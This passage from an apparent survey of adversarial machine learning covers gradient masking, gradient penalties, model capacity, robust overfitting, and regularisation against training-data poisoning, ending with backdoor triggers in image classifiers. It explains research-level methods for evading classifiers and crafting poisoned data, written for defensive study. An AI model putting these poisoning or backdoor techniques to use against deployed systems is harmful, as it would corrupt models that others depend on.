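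Yan, Guo and Zhang, in *Deep Defense* (2018), instead train the network to increase the change an attacker needs. They estimate that change with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly divides the score by the length of its gradient to find the nearest boundary. The estimate therefore depends on both how much the score must change and how steep its slope is. In a small CIFAR-10 network, this training doubled the change DeepFool needed and raised clean accuracy from 79.7% to 81.7%. But they tested the network only with DeepFool, which they had also used in training, and FGSM, so gradient masking remains possible.

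### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Penalties on the class scores, or logits, gave the clearest example of masking by a regulariser. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed penalising the difference between a network's logits for an image and for its attacked copy. It also proposed two penalties that take less computation because they need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits directly.

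Adversarially trained networks tend to have smaller logits, and *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) describes logit squeezing as a way to imitate this. But shrinking the logits does not by itself move the decision boundary. Halving all the logits cuts the logit pairing penalty to a quarter, so a network can reduce that penalty without becoming more robust. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) therefore analyses logit pairing as a penalty on the logits themselves.

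Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained such networks and varied the attack. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was:

| Training method | Unaltered digits | PGD, 40 steps, one start | PGD, 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
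| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |

The penalties that took little compute had created many local peaks in the loss surface where PGD got stuck, and only some starting points led to a mislabelled image. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained with logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7%.

Adversarial logit pairing held up on MNIST, but this version trains on attacked images, so the penalty may not be what made it robust. It did much worse on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had reported that it raised accuracy under targeted attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released network with up to 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20 and reduced its accuracy to 0.6% (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Kannan and colleagues replied that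 their figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

### How to test for masking

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it a strong warning sign when attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. Logit squeezing showed this pattern on MNIST, where an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs reduced accuracy to 54.1%, while standard PGD reduced it only to 70.6%. The true figure was 5% or less, so the gradient-free attack revealed the problem but not its full extent.

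Researchers have also used a checklist of five such signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass it and still rely on masking. A sound test therefore has to include serious attempts to break the defence:

- **Varied standard attacks.** AutoAttack combines gradient attacks that use different losses, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs no tuning, so a defender cannot weaken it by choosing poor settings.
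- **More effort.** Extra steps and random starts should make little difference once an attack is strong enough, and accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows.
- **Adaptive attacks.** The tester should also design an attack for the particular defence, for example by replacing a loss whose gradient vanishes. AutoAttack is a fixed set and may miss a weakness specific to one method.

### Smooth activations on ImageNet

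By these standards, early gradient penalties did not compete with adversarial training on large images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this largely to ReLU. A ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly between linear regions. Weight updates meant to reduce the gradient cannot account for these changes, so they may not reduce it.

They tested this on ResNet-50 networks by replacing ReLU with GeLU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner. Accuracy on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255, was:

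| Activation | Gradient penalty: unaltered | Gradient penalty: attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing the activation raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one or two points with adversarial training. The ReLU network failed because its training broke down, as its low clean accuracy shows, and not because of masking.

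Gradient penalties can work with ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks this way on CIFAR-10 and kept 41% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 54% for adversarial training. Their penalty compares the loss at two separate points, so it can capture a change in slope between them. However, their ImageNet networks had almost no robustness at the same budget.

For their main test, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, a modern image network with smooth activations. They started from a pre-trained network and trained it for 100 epochs with an L1 gradient penalty, using only unaltered images:

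| Training method | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. Doubling the steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Images that fooled the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised network than images made for it. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

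The penalty is hard to train with. Without an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate, performance collapsed even in smooth networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reached 39.6%, close to the 42.1% of an adversarially trained network of the same design. Both are far below the 73.7% record, so we can't tell from this comparison how the penalty would do against the best adversarial training.

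### The remaining gap

The slopes near the original images explain part of the difference on ImageNet. At the original images, the two robust Swin Transformers had almost identical gradients, with an average length of 0.31. Along the path of an attack, the gradient, curvature and loss all rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. The gap in accuracy also widened at larger attack budgets, though it stayed below ten points.

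Applying the penalty at attacked images instead of unaltered ones closes the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained network this way for one epoch and reached 56.5% robust accuracy. But the defender then has to run the attacks the penalty was meant to avoid. Increasing the penalty on unaltered images raised robust accuracy only to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

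Work from 2026 has not removed the trade-off between computation and coverage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still describes Jacobian penalties as computationally demanding, and recommends smoother activations to reduce curvature with less computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the repeated steps of PGD with a description of the linear region around each input, but an attack can cross into other regions. In *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026), a penalty on derivatives raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten-step PGD by only about one percentage point.

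## Whether smaller or simpler models are harder to evade

A stronger weight penalty usually makes a model harder to evade, but replacing the model with a smaller one often makes evasion easier. Robustness can require a more complicated decision boundary than a small network can learn, and a theorem shows that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. The best approach for images has been to train a large network and keep it from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay helps, but stopping training early helps more.

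### Three meanings of complexity

A model can be complex because it has many parameters, because its weights are large, or because its function is rough, meaning that the output changes sharply or often as the input changes. Only roughness matters directly to an attacker. The Lipschitz constant measures the function's steepest slope anywhere, and the average input gradient measures its typical slope near the data.

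Reducing one kind of complexity can increase another. Suppose the inputs 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 have the labels −, + and −. The function sin(kx) has one parameter, and its sign matches all three labels when k = 1011π. But the sign changes about every 0.001, and the input 0.1 is 0.0001 from a boundary. A rule with two parameters, positive between 0.005 and 0.05 and negative elsewhere, leaves 0.1 at a distance of 0.05 from the boundary, so an attacker needs a change 500 times as large.

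A limit on k would rule out the rough function, so penalising the size of the weight works in this case. It often doesn't work in networks with normalisation layers, because shrinking most of the weights leaves the function unchanged. An L1 penalty reduces the number of weights in use, but the remaining ones may have to be larger, which helps an attacker who changes only a few features.

### The same model with a weak and a strong penalty

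The most systematic evidence that simpler models are harder to evade comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They define complexity as a model's capacity to fit its training data, and control it mainly through the regularisation penalty. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each of five classifiers. For the linear SVM, C was 100 in the weakly regularised version and 0.01 in the strongly regularised one. The neural network had two hidden layers, with a weight decay of zero in the weakly regularised version and 0.01 (0.005 for malware) in the other.

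One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 5,900 training images and an L2 attack. The other was to detect Android malware from 5,000 of Drebin's features, with an attacker who could only add features. A third data set, of faces, served only for poisoning attacks. The attacker had perfect knowledge, and the table shows the percentage of digits misclassified and of malicious apps missed, with the weakly regularised version first:

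| Classifier | Digits, L2 budget 1 | Digits, L2 budget 2 | Malware, 5 added features | Malware, 30 added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 100 / 79 | 98 / 27 | 100 / 95 |
| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 57 | 100 / 100 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 / 83 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 34 | 100 / 100 |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 17 / 10 | 81 / 66 | 49 / 17 | 91 / 75 |
| Neural network | 34 / 19 | 90 / 76 | 57 / 36 | 100 / 97 |

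The strongly regularised version of every classifier had smaller input gradients and was harder to evade at small budgets. In a separate test on the digits, raising a neural network's weight decay step by step reduced both its average gradient and its error under attack. But the benefit mostly disappeared at the largest budget in the table for each task, and an L2 budget of 5 was enough to fool all ten classifiers on every digit.

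On the digits, the penalty barely affected accuracy before any attack, since every version had a clean error of 1% to 3%. On malware, the strongly regularised neural network missed 11% of malicious apps before any attack, compared with 5% for the other version.

These comparisons hold only within one type of classifier. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients on the digits, but the ridge classifier was easier to evade. The weakly regularised Gaussian SVM was slightly harder to evade than the strongly regularised linear one.

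### Attacks prepared on another model

When an attacker has to prepare an L2 attack on a substitute model, and the loss is roughly linear near the input, the attack raises the target's loss by

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A penalty on the target reduces its gradient but can also make its direction easier to predict. Demontis and colleagues trained pairs of linear SVMs on separate samples of the same digits. The average cosine was 0.14 for the weakly regularised pair and 0.88 for the strongly regularised pair, or angles of roughly 82° and 28°. Without a strong penalty, the direction of the weights depends largely on accidents of the sample, as one would expect if the boundary tilts to fit individual images.

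Strongly regularised models made better substitutes. With an L2 budget of 2, attacks prepared on the strongly regularised linear SVM fooled the other classifiers on 69% of digits on average, compared with 22% for attacks prepared on the weakly regularised one. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise attackers to use a simple substitute.

The smaller gradients still outweighed this drawback for the defender. The same strong substitute fooled the weakly regularised SVM on 80% of digits and the strongly regularised one on 70%. Zimmer and Karame found the opposite for deep networks, where weak weight decay helped against transfer attacks, so this result may not extend beyond small models.

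### Smaller trees and pruned networks

Demontis and colleagues also tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Limiting the trees to eight levels made them smaller but did not make the forest harder to evade on the digits. Attacks prepared on other models with an L2 budget of 1 fooled both versions on about half the images. This happened because some trees tested whether a pixel was brighter than a threshold very close to black, and shallow trees can have such thresholds as easily as deep ones. In one example the threshold was 0.002, and raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's output.

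Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, has a similarly uncertain effect, because the remaining function can be smoother or rougher than the original. Mądry and colleagues noticed that adversarial training on handwritten digits tended to produce sparser weights after the first layer. This shows that a robust network can be sparse, but not that removing weights from an ordinary network makes it robust. The first layer had also learned to apply thresholds to the pixels, which may have masked the gradient. An attack that used no gradients showed that PGD had greatly overestimated this network's robustness to L2 changes.

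### Why robust boundaries can need more capacity

A simple boundary may separate the training points but not the regions an attacker can reach from them. For example, a horizontal line at height 0.25 separates positive inputs at (0, 0) and (4, 0) from a negative input at (2, 0.5). If the attacker can move each feature by up to 0.5, the negative input can reach (2, 0), halfway between the two positive inputs. Any straight line that keeps (2, 0) on the negative side puts at least one positive input there too. A curved boundary can protect all three inputs, because the regions the attacker can reach from them do not overlap.

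Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network for classifying digits. The smallest version had layers of 2 and 4 filters, followed by 64 hidden units. Small versions trained against PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3 gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could produce an accurate classifier of the same size. Larger versions learned to resist the attack.

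On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide, which gives roughly a hundred times as many weights. The attack was PGD at 8/255, and the last column gives the loss on the images used in training, altered or not:

| Training and network | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.7% | 0.8% | 0.004 |
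| Ordinary, wide | 95.2% | 3.5% | 0.004 |
| Adversarial, standard | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Adversarial, wide | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.02 |

Widening the network helped little without adversarial training. With adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by eight points but robust accuracy by only two. The wide network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. Its loss on them was 0.02, which corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the correct class, while the narrow network's loss was 1.11, which corresponds to 33%. Lack of capacity was therefore no longer the main problem for the wide network, which resisted attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones.

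Later comparisons also found larger models harder to evade. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that, with the same training settings, ResNet-18 reached 48.5% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 and a larger, wider network reached 52.2%. Hu and colleagues' certified networks improved with extra width but hardly with extra depth, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to robustness. Even the record-holding CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images.

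In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, the small network with weight decay did much better than a large one only when the pixel changes were random, so it is not a strong counterexample.

### A lower limit on the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Let there be n training examples with d features each, and a family of functions with p parameters. The theorem assumes that:

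- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1.
- The labels contain noise. Even someone who knew the true pattern could not predict them exactly, and the best possible mean squared error is σ² > 0.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that the value of any smooth function is close to its average for nearly all inputs. Suitably scaled Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
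- The function changes smoothly as its parameters change, and no parameter is larger than some fixed power of n and d.

Then, with high probability, every function f in the family that fits the training data better than the noise level by an amount a has a large Lipschitz constant:

if mean squared training error ≤ σ² − a, then Lip(f) ≥ about (a/σ) × √(nd/p)

"About" hides constants and logarithms. The theorem uses L2 distances, for inputs scaled to a length of around 1.

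To see why, suppose the labels are random and equal to +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L stays so close to its average on most inputs that it can reach at least one of the two labels only with a probability of about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n examples is then about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about

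e^(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For a numerical illustration, take 60,000 examples with 100 features and ignore the constants, the logarithms and the factor a/σ:

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10 |
| 600,000 | 3.2 |
| 6,000,000 | 1 |

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes d times as many, where d is the dimension of the inputs. Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough when the inputs are well separated. Their construction places a smooth bump at each training input, using d parameters for the bump's position and one for its height.

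Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the limit. Bubeck and Sellke show that distilling one into a small network improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the original. The same counting argument applies to pruning. If s of P weights remain, choosing which to keep adds only about s × log P to the exponent, so s still largely determines how smooth the network can be.

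### How far the theorem applies to real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compare the theorem with the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but call the comparison "highly speculative". Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the theorem suggests that a smooth fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

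"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion, and the paper suggests that this gap may be why good robust models did not yet exist. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. One study the paper cites puts this at about 40 for ImageNet, which with 14 million images would require only about 560 million parameters. The theorem is therefore too imprecise for a defender to use in choosing the size of an image network.

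Bubeck and Sellke's bound also applies only to the function's steepest slope anywhere, its Lipschitz constant. They note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared gradient, so a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that most inputs are easy to attack. A large parameter count p makes a smooth network possible but does not guarantee one, which fits the poor robustness of the wide network after ordinary training.

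Recent work has extended the theorem. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, two-layer networks with weights of any size. They had shown that the theorem holds for networks with three or more layers only if the weights are limited. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before.

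### When adversarial training goes on too long

The gap between training and test results in the wide network turned out to be common. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on new images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. For L∞ attacks, robust accuracy was:

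| Data set | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the fall. Early stopping largely prevented it, and made plain adversarial training perform as well as newer methods that had seemed to improve on it.

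Rice and colleagues then compared early stopping with other ways to prevent overfitting, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the early-stopping row, the first figure is for the network they selected using 1,000 images held out from training:

| Method | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
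| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Additional unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Even with the best coefficient tested, an L2 penalty gave robust accuracy eight points lower than early stopping did. Adding the penalty to early stopping gained at most half a point. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting also kept the network from learning the task well. Only additional data made a large difference, and only when combined with early stopping.

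Theory gives a reason to expect robust training to need more data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites a 2018 result that, for two classes with Gaussian inputs, learning to resist L∞ attacks takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, which makes √d about 55, although real photographs are not Gaussian.

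Rice and colleagues also varied the width of the network. Longer training reduced robust accuracy at every width, but wider networks generally had higher robust accuracy, both at their best point and at the end of training. Adding parameters and fitting the training data more closely therefore had different effects, although people describe both as greater complexity. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can also avoid the limit in their theorem, which applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level.

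### Setting weight decay in adversarial training

Adversarial training normally adds a weight decay term, (λ/2)‖w‖₂², to the loss on attacked images. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists the settings of 21 methods for CIFAR-10. Four used a λ of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. A small change in λ could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is more than the gains reported for many new methods. A comparison between two defences may therefore mostly reflect their decay settings.

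With smaller values, the network learned faster but overfitted more. A value of 0.0005 still gave the best robust accuracy when the researchers lowered the learning rate earlier, before overfitting began. But the best value depends on the network. With several alternatives to ReLU, 0.0005 gave much worse results, so the researchers used 0.00005 instead.

This sensitivity is compatible with the weak results that Rice and colleagues found for L2 penalties. They tested whether a penalty could replace early stopping, whereas *Bag of Tricks* compared weight decay settings using each network's best checkpoint. Some decay is useful in addition to early stopping. In networks with normalisation layers, part of its benefit may come from changing the size of the training steps rather than from producing simpler functions.

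Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, report a far larger benefit. They found that PGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 65.93 percentage points without a defence, but did not lower it when they combined adversarial training with an L2 penalty. This is hard to believe because the best networks still lose many points to standard attacks, and it is more likely that the attack was weak or faulty.

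### Fitting the data exactly can hurt without noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), by Donhauser and colleagues, shows that regularisation can reduce robust error even when every label is correct, so label noise is not the only reason to avoid a perfect fit. The earlier example of an SVM boundary tilted by one noisy image suggests how this can happen. The boundary would have tilted just as far if the image had been correctly labelled but unusual, such as an oddly written digit.

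*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) likewise treats fitting the training data exactly as a source of poor robustness, although some methods that do so have the best possible error rates on unaltered data.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that if the classes are well separated and the attack is small enough, infinitely many large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. The required network size depends on how smooth the true pattern is. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that ordinary training would find them.

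### Choosing a size and a penalty

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different changes to the model. Demontis and colleagues mainly varied the penalty within each type of classifier, on tasks that even the strongly regularised versions could mostly learn. Mądry and colleagues varied the size of the network, on tasks where small networks could not learn to resist the attack. The theorem also concerns size, but it bounds the steepest slope anywhere, whereas the experiments on penalties measured the average slope at test inputs.

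A defender can tell which situation applies by comparing robust accuracy on the training data with robust accuracy on held-out data. If training robust accuracy is low, the model is too small or the penalty too strong, and more regularisation will probably reduce robustness further. If it is high but held-out robust accuracy is much lower, the model is overfitting, and earlier stopping, more data or somewhat stronger weight decay is likely to help more than a smaller network. Both measurements need an attack strong enough to rule out gradient masking.

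## How regularisation works differently against poisoned training data

In a table of possible defences in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) listed regularisation against every kind of training-time attack but against none of the attacks on a finished classifier. For those they suggested hiding information from the attacker and adding randomness. They called this part of the paper speculative, but later experiments partly support it. A strong penalty reduces the damage from poisoned data, provided the defender chooses its strength using examples the attacker could not alter. The penalty limits how far the training data can move the weights, whereas against evasion it limits how far changes to an input can move the score.

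### How far one example can move the weights

Barreno and colleagues gave two reasons for recommending regularisation. The penalty makes the learned function smoother, which removes complexity an attacker might exploit. It also makes the classifier depend less on fitting the data exactly, which reduces the influence of anyone who controls some of the data, but also reduces the influence of legitimate data.

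The second reason has an exact form in the theory of stability. A learning algorithm is stable if changing one training example hardly changes the result. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used this property to limit the error of regularised algorithms on new data, without any attacker in mind. Suppose training minimises

average hinge loss over n examples + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

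with no bias term and no input longer than R. Moving the weights by one unit changes the loss on one example by at most R, and that example makes up 1/n of the average, so it can pull on the weights with a force of at most R/n. The penalty's resistance grows by λ for each unit the weights move. The two forces balance at

change in weights due to one example ≤ R/(λn)

and the score of any input then changes by at most R²/(λn). *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* gives the general limit as a constant divided by λn, and refers to Bousquet and Elisseeff for the proof.

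If an attacker supplies a share p of the examples, their effects add up to at most pR²/λ. With 1,000 examples and R = 1, the limits are:

| λ | Effect of one example on a score | Effect of 50 examples (5%) | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.4 |

The last column follows from comparing the trained weights with all-zero weights, which have an average loss of 1 and no penalty. The penalty on the trained weights therefore cannot exceed 1, so their length is at most √(2/λ). Scores shrink as λ grows, but the limit on the attacker's influence shrinks faster. With 50 poisoned examples, this limit falls from 35% to 4% of the largest possible score.

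More data make a single bad example less important, but they don't help against an attacker who supplies a fixed share of the data. If that share doubles, the regularisation strength λ has to double to keep the limit the same. For evasion, the corresponding limit is the attacker's budget times the dual norm of the weights, and neither the number of training examples n nor the poisoned share p appears in it.

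### An attack with two levels

An evader works against fixed weights. A poisoner has to predict how training will respond, because every change to the data changes the weights. This makes poisoning an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

maximise over the poisoned points: loss of w* on clean data

where w* minimises: loss on the training data, including the poisoned points, + λ × penalty(w)

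In the theorem of Xu and colleagues on support vector machines, an adversary also disturbs training points, but does so after the defender has chosen the weights, and the loss is measured on the disturbed points. This differs from poisoning, where the adversary acts before the defender chooses the weights and the loss that matters is on clean inputs.

Finding the most damaging poisoned points exactly is usually impractical, so researchers approximate them. They copy some real examples, give the copies the wrong label, and adjust their features step by step to raise the model's loss on clean data. To choose each adjustment, they train the model for a set number of steps, then work backwards through those steps to calculate how a small change in each poisoned point would have altered the final weights. This method can miss the most damaging attack, so tests that rely on it may understate the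 danger.

Earlier studies of such attacks, including Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, held λ constant however much of the data the attacker corrupted. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that this makes regularisation look weaker than it is, because a defender can choose λ again when the data change. They give the defender a small trusted set of clean examples and write the problem as

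minimise over λ, maximise over the poisoned points: loss of w* on the trusted set

with w* defined as before. The attacker has perfect knowledge, including of the trusted set, but cannot alter it.

Ordinary cross-validation can't replace a trusted set, because it splits the same poisoned data into training and validation parts. Poisoned points end up in both, so fitting them well raises a classifier's validation score.

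### Choosing λ again after the attack

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, presented the logistic regression part of the 2020 work in a shorter form. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, then extended the tests to more data, heavier poisoning and L1 penalties:

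| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted examples | 171 | 500, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 |
| Largest share poisoned | 16.6% | 35% |
| Tasks | Handwritten 0s and 8s; T-shirts and pullovers; dogs and fish | Handwritten 0s and 8s; trousers and pullovers; aeroplanes and frogs |
| Penalties | L2 | L2 and L1 |
| Neural networks | 266,433 parameters | 25,393 and 198,785 parameters |

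In all the logistic regression experiments, the attack raised the test error sharply when there was little or no regularisation. Choosing λ by cross-validation before the attack gave hardly more protection. A very large λ kept the error steady under attack, but the model underfitted and made more errors when the training data was clean. Choosing λ on the trusted set kept the error low without an attack and, under heavy poisoning, close to the error with the very large λ.

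Neural networks benefited more. In the 2020 tests, a network with almost no penalty had a 12% error on dogs and fish when 16.6% of its training data were poisoned. With λ chosen on the trusted set, the error rose only moderately and levelled off once the poisoned share reached about 10%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that a penalty helps networks more because their flexibility gives a poisoner more ways to bend the decision boundary.

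The chosen λ rose with the share of poisoned data, as the stability limit would suggest. In the 2023 tests it eventually levelled off, probably because a stronger penalty would have lost more accuracy than it saved. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests that the attack mainly changed those layers. But separate values gave about the same test error as a single λ for the whole network.

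A larger trusted set did not always help. It gave a lower error under attack than a smaller set for aeroplanes and frogs, but a higher one for the handwritten digits and the clothing. The attacker in these tests knows the trusted examples and designs the poison against them. When there are few trusted examples, the poison may overfit them and do less harm to other inputs.

These experiments show that a fixed λ is a poor way to test regularisation, but not that choosing λ is the best use of trusted data. A defender could also train on the trusted examples or use them to find suspicious examples in the rest of the training data. For a task as easy as telling 0s from 8s, 500 trusted examples might be enough on their own to train a good classifier. The attacks also aimed only to raise the overall error. An attacker who wants one particular input misclassified may succeed without causing the defender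 to choose a larger λ, because the loss on the trusted set hardly changes.

### When the attacker targets the choice of features

The stability limit applies to the L2 penalty. An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and small changes in the data can affect which ones. Suppose "money" and "cash" nearly always occur together in spam, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. Their correlations with the spam label are 0.50 and 0.49. A few poisoned messages that contain only "money" then lower its correlation from 0.50 to 0.48. With features scaled to unit variance and λ = 0.1, the weights are:

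| Method | Weights on "money" and "cash" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (L1) | 0.40 and 0 | 0 and 0.39 |
| Ridge regression (L2) | 0.28 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0.28 |

The lasso drops one word and adopts the other, while ridge regression only shifts some weight between them.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this in a detector of malicious PDF files. They trained the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net on 300 files described by the counts of 114 keywords. They capped each count at 20, because otherwise an attacker could use a huge count to give one file unlimited influence on training. The cap also keeps R finite in the stability limit. Adding 75 poisoned files, 20% of the enlarged training set, raised the lasso's error from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less harm.

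The features changed much sooner than the error. Xiao and colleagues compared the k most heavily weighted features before and after the attack with an index that corrects for chance:

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

where d is the total number of features and r is how many the two sets share. With 114 features and k = 30, two random sets share about eight, which gives an index of zero, and identical sets give 1. Poisoning less than 5% of the data brought the lasso's index close to zero. Ridge regression was more stable, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to its more even weights.

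They conclude that the attacker can almost completely control which features the lasso selects. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since the attack aimed to raise the error and not to get particular features chosen. An index of zero means the new set resembles the old one no more than a random set would. But an attacker who could steer the selection might prepare for evasion by making the detector rely on features that are easy to change later.

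Keeping the training data secret may help in some cases. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some feature selection problems, an attacker who sees the data can find an "unstable" feature and get the lasso to select it with a few poisoned examples, while an attacker who cannot see the data very probably fails. In the PDF experiment, however, attackers who had only a separate sample of 300 files did about as much damage as those who knew the actual training set.

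Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that Xiao and colleagues fixed λ before the attack. When Carnerero-Cano's group chose λ using trusted data, L1 and L2 penalties reduced the damage to accuracy by similar amounts. The selected features still changed as poisoning increased, though less than without a penalty, and a large L2 penalty kept them more stable than a large L1 penalty did. Choosing λ again is therefore a reasonable way to protect an L1 classifier's accuracy, but it helps less when the selected features themselves matter, for example when a company uses them to decide what to measure.

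### Backdoors

Backdoor attacks leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The planted pattern, or trigger, may be a small patch in the corner of some training images, which the attacker labels with the class they want the patch to produce. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied how readily classifiers learn such a trigger by minimising

loss on clean data + β × loss on triggered data + λ × penalty(w)

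and raising β gradually from 0 to 1. The faster the loss on new triggered images falls as β rises, the more vulnerable the classifier is.

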